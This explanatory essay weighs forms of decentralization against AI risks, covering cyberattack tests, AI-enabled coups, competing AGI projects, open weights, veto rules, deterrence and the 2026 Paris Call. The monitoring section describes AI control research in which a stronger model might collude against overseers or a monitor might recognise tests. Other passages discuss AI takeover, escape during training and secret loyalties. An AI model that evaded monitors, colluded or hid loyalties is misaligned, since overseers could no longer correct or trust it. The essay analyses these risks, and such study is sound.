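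All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were against the same network, so they show that the model could reliably beat that design but are not evidence about other designs. If an AI system attacked ten separate networks and had an independent 80% chance of breaking into each, at least one would survive 89% of the time. If the chance were 99%, at least one would survive only about 10% of the time. Dividing vital systems among networks therefore helps against a good attacker but not against a nearly perfect one, and it helps less if the networks run the same software.

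The low cost also removes the protection that small or remote organizations have had from being too unimportant to attack. Skilled human attackers are scarce and have to choose their targets, but copies of the model could attack 1,000 networks like Zero Energy at the same time for roughly $168,000, or about $168 each.

This test did not examine physical disconnection, which is different from separate ownership. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organizations to expose less to the internet. A water company that can run its pumps without an outside connection has a barrier that ten connected companies with different owners may lack. The barrier is weaker if staff regularly bring in outside software or data, and, like a closed border, it is hard to maintain for long.

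Restraint by one developer would not keep such abilities rare. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's easier network test, in April 2026. In tests of hacking skills, AISI also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. These tests covered models up to February 2026, and AISI cautioned that open models might not match the larger advances made since then.

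### Many products, few suppliers

Thousands of AI models are available, but a few companies supply the best ones and the equipment they run on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the strongest public models. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC also makes Google's AI chips, so a customer who switches from Nvidia to Google still depends on factories in Taiwan. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together provide more than half of the world's rented cloud computing.

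AI models are less varied than one would expect from their number because developers often build new models from existing ones. In the data that Kim and colleagues used, a version of Meta's Llama that could process images gave the same wrong answer as the text model it was built on for 97% of the questions that both missed.

Reliance on a few suppliers makes it more likely that many systems fail at once, even if it does not make failures more common. Suppose 900 hospitals each depend on an AI system that has a 1% chance of a disabling fault each year. On average, nine hospitals a year lose their system, however many suppliers there are. If the systems fail independently, the chance of at least 300 hospitals losing theirs in the same year is practically zero. If three suppliers each serve 300 hospitals, and a fault disables all of a supplier's systems together, the chance is about 3%.

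Three suppliers are still much safer than one if the aim is to keep some hospitals running, though less so if they share risks, for instance by renting computers from the same cloud company.

A break in chip supply would cause harm more slowly than a faulty model or a cloud failure, because chips already in use would keep working and hospitals would have time to adapt. A fault in a widely used model could reach all of its customers with the next update, much as a faulty software update spread to CrowdStrike's customers.

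## Forms of decentralization proposed against AI risk

AI could harm people in several ways, and each calls for a different kind of separation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an open takeover by a powerful system with smaller harms that accumulate and weaken economies and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. People could also use AI to harm one another or take power.

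### Matching remedies to dangers

If a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus or shut down a power grid, the result is still an epidemic or a blackout, so the usual precautions apply: food stocks, border controls, and staff who can run pumps and signals by hand. But AI might let the group launch several attacks at once. If a country had to close its borders while its ports, hospitals and payment systems were failing, each backup would need to work without the others.

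A small group could also use AI to seize a government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who might refuse. If a coup needs ten commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. Replacing the commanders with AI systems that obey the plotter would remove the risk of refusal.

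Davidson and colleagues worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems trained to have secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the strongest AI. They recommend sharing powerful AI among several independent institutions and inspecting systems for hidden loyalties. Institutional dispersal is the main protection against these risks, and geographic dispersal offers little.

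Food stocks and divided government are unlikely to help for long once a misaligned system has taken over, so safety depends on preventing any developer from building such a system and losing control of it. A human coup could also make an AI takeover easier, because coup leaders who had replaced their soldiers and officials with AI would have few ways to resist it.

| Danger | Separation that might help | Main weakness |
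|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted epidemic or attack on infrastructure | Food stocks, closed borders, manual operation | Several attacks may come at once |
| Small group seizing power with AI | Many people and institutions whose cooperation the group needs | They may all rely on the same AI system |
| Gradual disempowerment | Places that keep human skills and decisions | Competition pushes every place the same way |
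| Takeover by misaligned AI | Several bodies that can stop a project beforehand | One project beyond their reach may be enough |

### One developer or several

Forethought expects that merging Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship more likely (*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, 2024). Separate projects can expose one another's misconduct, and competition for customers gives more people access to advanced AI. A merged project would have no Western rival and would probably work very closely with the US government. Few outsiders would have the skill to find secret loyalties in its AI systems.

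Competition gives each AI project a reason to hurry and neglect safety. Merging Western projects would remove much of that pressure within the West, although regulation might reduce it too. Companies may also compete to look safer, for example by publishing safety research or scrutinizing their rivals' systems.

Merging American AI projects into one could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling computer chips might lengthen America's lead, and a country far ahead has time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but thieves would have more reason to attack it.

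Forethought's best guess is that merging AGI projects into one would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought stresses that it is very unsure, and it can rely only on arguments about incentives, since nobody has tried either arrangement with AGI. Its most persuasive argument is that a single project could ignore its checks and balances once it became powerful enough.

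But a merger would reduce the number of chances to make a fatal mistake. Suppose one careful project has a 2% chance of building a misaligned system that takes over. With five such projects, each failing independently, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. If competition makes them hurry and raises each project's chance to 3%, that combined chance rises to 14.1%. Assuming a dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover, the five hurried projects would be safer than the one careful project only if they lowered the risk of dictatorship by more than about 12 percentage points. Nobody knows the risk of takeover or dictatorship well enough to say whether they would.

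If the five projects trained their systems so similarly that either all would fail or none would, having five would make a failure no more likely than having one. But the projects would also be poor judges of one another's systems.

A joint project of several governments might avoid part of the conflict, because each of several governments could block the decisions of a single development effort. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a self-described unfinished work, examines this idea. Such a project would reduce the number of chances to make a mistake only if countries and companies outside it also held back.

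### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, no company or government can cut users off from the model, and independent researchers can search it for faults or secret loyalties. Publication also shortens any monopoly on the best model. If open models trail the best private ones by a few months, a group with exclusive access has only that long to exploit its advantage.

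A few months might be enough for a coup, though, and the largest models need more chips than most people can afford. Modified versions of a published model also tend to share the original's mistakes.

The main drawback is that nobody can undo a release. A company that learns its model will help users make a pathogen can correct the version it runs for all its customers, but not the copies people have downloaded. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. In Sotos's model, every extra person able to cause a disaster adds to the risk, so publishing an AI model that gives people this ability would be dangerous even if nearly all its users were harmless.

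Open release is easiest to justify for models whose worst misuse the world can already withstand. A developer could give hospitals, software companies and other defenders early access, and publish the weights only after they had prepared. Even with this delay, open release would not stop a misaligned system from taking over, and it could mean that copies of the system were already running on more computers.

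### Buterin's defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme called d/acc in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that make attacks harder without putting one authority in charge. Examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccine development and more secure software.

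Some of these defences can stop an epidemic together even if none could alone. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others on average. If cleaner air prevents half of those infections, each case still leads to 1.5 more and the epidemic grows. If rapid tests then prevent half of the rest, each case leads to only 0.75 more and the outbreak dies out. This works whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist using an AI model, and no government has to identify the terrorist first.

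There is much better evidence that individual measures, such as vaccines, work than that defence can keep ahead of attack in every field. Some defensive tools can also help attackers. For example, a program that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. If a misaligned system were far more capable than people, it could look for weaknesses that the defenders had overlooked.

Defensive technology may also arrive too late. Fitting filters in most of the world's buildings could take many years, while AI abilities can change greatly in one year. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin acknowledges this possibility and considers ways to slow AI down.

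### Monitors and outside testers

An AI monitor from a different company may still share the errors of the model it checks. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tried relying on a difference in ability instead. They had a weaker model, which they trusted not to be scheming against them, read code written by a stronger one and pass the most suspicious pieces to people to check.

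A weak AI model monitoring a stronger one may miss a subtle attack, and the problem grows as the stronger model improves. A second copy of the strong model would understand more, but it might cooperate with the first against the people in charge. To address this, researchers mixed in code they had sabotaged themselves and checked whether the monitor reported it. This test can expose a monitor that ignores known kinds of attack, but it may not expose one that recognizes the test. The company running the monitors can also overrule them or switch them off, so this approach disperses the work of checking but leaves control with the company.

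Outside testers and regulators could have more authority. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), a philosophical paper on how humanity might survive advanced AI, compares licensing, which requires developers to get permission before releasing a product, with liability, which lets them release it freely but makes them pay for any damage. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would leave no court to award damages.

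Licensing could prevent such a disaster if the regulator acts early enough. A rule that applies only at release would not cover a system that escaped during training or internal use. The regulator would also need access to the model, staff who understood it, and legal power to stop the company, since a tester who can only publish a worrying report cannot make the company act on it.

### Building and refusing

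Decentralization can mean letting more people build powerful AI, or letting more people stop it, and these have opposite effects on the risk of a fatal launch. Suppose that any developer or regulator has a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, and an 80% chance of recognizing a safe system as safe. If they judge independently, the rule for combining their judgments makes an enormous difference:

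| Who can approve a launch | Chance that a dangerous system launches | Chance that a safe system launches |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of five developers | 41% | Nearly 100% |
| Any three of five bodies | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five bodies together | 0.001% | 33% |

Letting any of the five developers act alone risks the unilateralist's curse. Requiring all five bodies to consent almost eliminates dangerous launches but blocks two-thirds of the safe systems, some of which might have cured diseases. A body might also refuse for selfish reasons, such as protecting a national company. Majority voting allows fewer dangerous launches and blocks fewer safe systems than a single developer would.

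The results change if the five bodies make the same mistakes. Suppose half of each body's chance of approving a dangerous system comes from a flawed test that all of them use. The chance that all five approve it rises from 0.001% to 5%. Majority voting would approve it 5.1% of the time, so requiring unanimity would add almost no protection while blocking most safe systems. With five developers acting alone, the shared flaw lowers the risk from 41% to 27% because their mistakes coincide more often.

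Five regulators should therefore share some tests and keep others of their own, even though using only common tests would make their results easier to compare. They also need authority over every developer able to build the dangerous system. A developer outside their authority still has a 10% chance of launching it, however carefully the regulators oversee the others.

Hardware controls might make a refusal enforceable. Cappelen and colleagues see promise in monitoring the specialized chips that large models need, because these are scarce and extremely hard to make. In the 2025 essay, Buterin suggests building large-scale AI hardware that keeps running only if three international bodies renew its permission every week. The permission would apply to all such machines or none, so the bodies could not single out one company. But older chips would lack the control, and a country with its own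 chip factories could leave it out. Developers might also learn to train dangerous systems on less hardware.

### Deterrence between states

Countries that cannot agree on a shared veto might impose one by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from gaining overwhelming superiority through AI. It could spy on the rival's project and sabotage it with covert cyberattacks, then bomb its data centres if those methods failed. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and expect it to discourage states from racing for dominance.

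This would protect the world from misaligned AI only if governments noticed dangerous projects in time. Satellites can spot a huge data centre but can't detect a better training method. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that has plainly happened. A state that wanted to stop an AI project would have to act beforehand on uncertain intelligence, and a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers.

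Geographic dispersal would make an AI project harder to sabotage. If a strike has a 90% chance of disabling any one data centre, the chance of disabling all ten data centres in a group is about 35%, assuming the strikes succeed or fail independently. Spreading a training run over distant sites makes it slower and more complicated, but a government that feared attack might do it anyway, and dispersal would then protect the dangerous project rather than the people it endangered.

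Deterrence would not restrain a small group that governments had failed to notice, and no one can rely on it once a powerful misaligned system exists. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humans could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

### Do the layers of safety share the same holes?

No single proposal has to work perfectly if others can make up for its failures. Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive. Scientific obstacles might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban AI research. Powerful AI systems might have goals that give them no reason to destroy people. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system that meant to destroy them.

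If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. That chance falls to one in 10,000 if each layer has a 90% chance of working, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. The paper considers survival over thousands of years. It counts a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not political rule by AI that leaves people free in their personal lives.

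Each layer's chance of working has to be estimated for cases where the earlier layers have failed. Oversight might have an even chance of working in general but a lower chance against systems with hostile goals, which would try to evade it. If its chance of working falls to 10% in that case, the total risk rises from 6.25% to 11.25%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each layer faces its own difficulties, but they acknowledge that goals and oversight share some. Both depend on fallible people and tools and must work almost perfectly for a very long time, and conflict between humans and AI undermines both.

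A ban is more independent of those two because it does not require anyone to understand or control a powerful system. Its difficulties are political, since the whole world has to take part and each developer hopes to gain from continuing while bearing only a share of the danger. The same competition can also weaken those two layers, because a company in a hurry will spend less time on its systems' goals and on oversight. Competition could therefore cause three of the four layers to fail together.

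One layer can also weaken another. In an example from the paper, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because no disaster occurs, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that people counting on a ban may have reason to prefer liability to licensing, because licensing prevents more of the accidents that might frighten governments into acting.

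Relying on an early accident to bring about a ban would be dangerous. The paper points out that accidents do not always lead to bans. Air pollution, for example, kills about seven million people a year, and polluting machines remain legal. An early accident might also be far larger than expected. The paper acknowledges that a near miss could be enough to persuade governments, so requiring companies to report near misses could provide the warning before anyone dies.

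Cappelen and colleagues describe two less likely ways for humanity to survive that involve dispersal. In the first, people might escape to Mars or keep moving through space, but only if the AI systems let them go. Cappelen and colleagues would not count this as survival if only a few people escaped and their numbers stayed low for thousands of years. In the second, several misaligned systems might keep one another in check and never destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this balance would last, because new abilities would keep upsetting it.

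### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

Governments have begun to coordinate but so far have created no international body that can stop an AI project. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments among the original signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and says others can still join.

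A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It names nine companies and omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

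The signers promise to develop a common framework for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, which rules that apply only at release would miss. However, each developer would control its own shutdowns. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to decide when it is. They recognize that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, but do not agree to stop releasing such models.

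Signers of the declaration commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. A country with strict standards could therefore refuse to allow a release. But the declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power. The declaration will help governments learn about dangers sooner, but it leaves most of the power to refuse a release where it was.

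On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. That month, President Trump gathered AI executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

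At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework could begin with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. The next day Guterres told the Security Council that companies building AI systems must also be accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

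Participants at the Barbados summit also asked for wider access to AI. They proposed regional pools of chips that would give countries a basic level of computing power, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. These requests are compatible with strict control of the most powerful systems if the shared computers are too small to train them. The pools could also support that control by giving countries somewhere to test foreign models for themselves.

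Guterres's proposal would work as a shared veto only if it covered the United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest models. If either stayed out, the member countries could still ban its systems within their borders. A ban might protect them from a faulty product, but not from a misaligned system that had escaped its developer's control.
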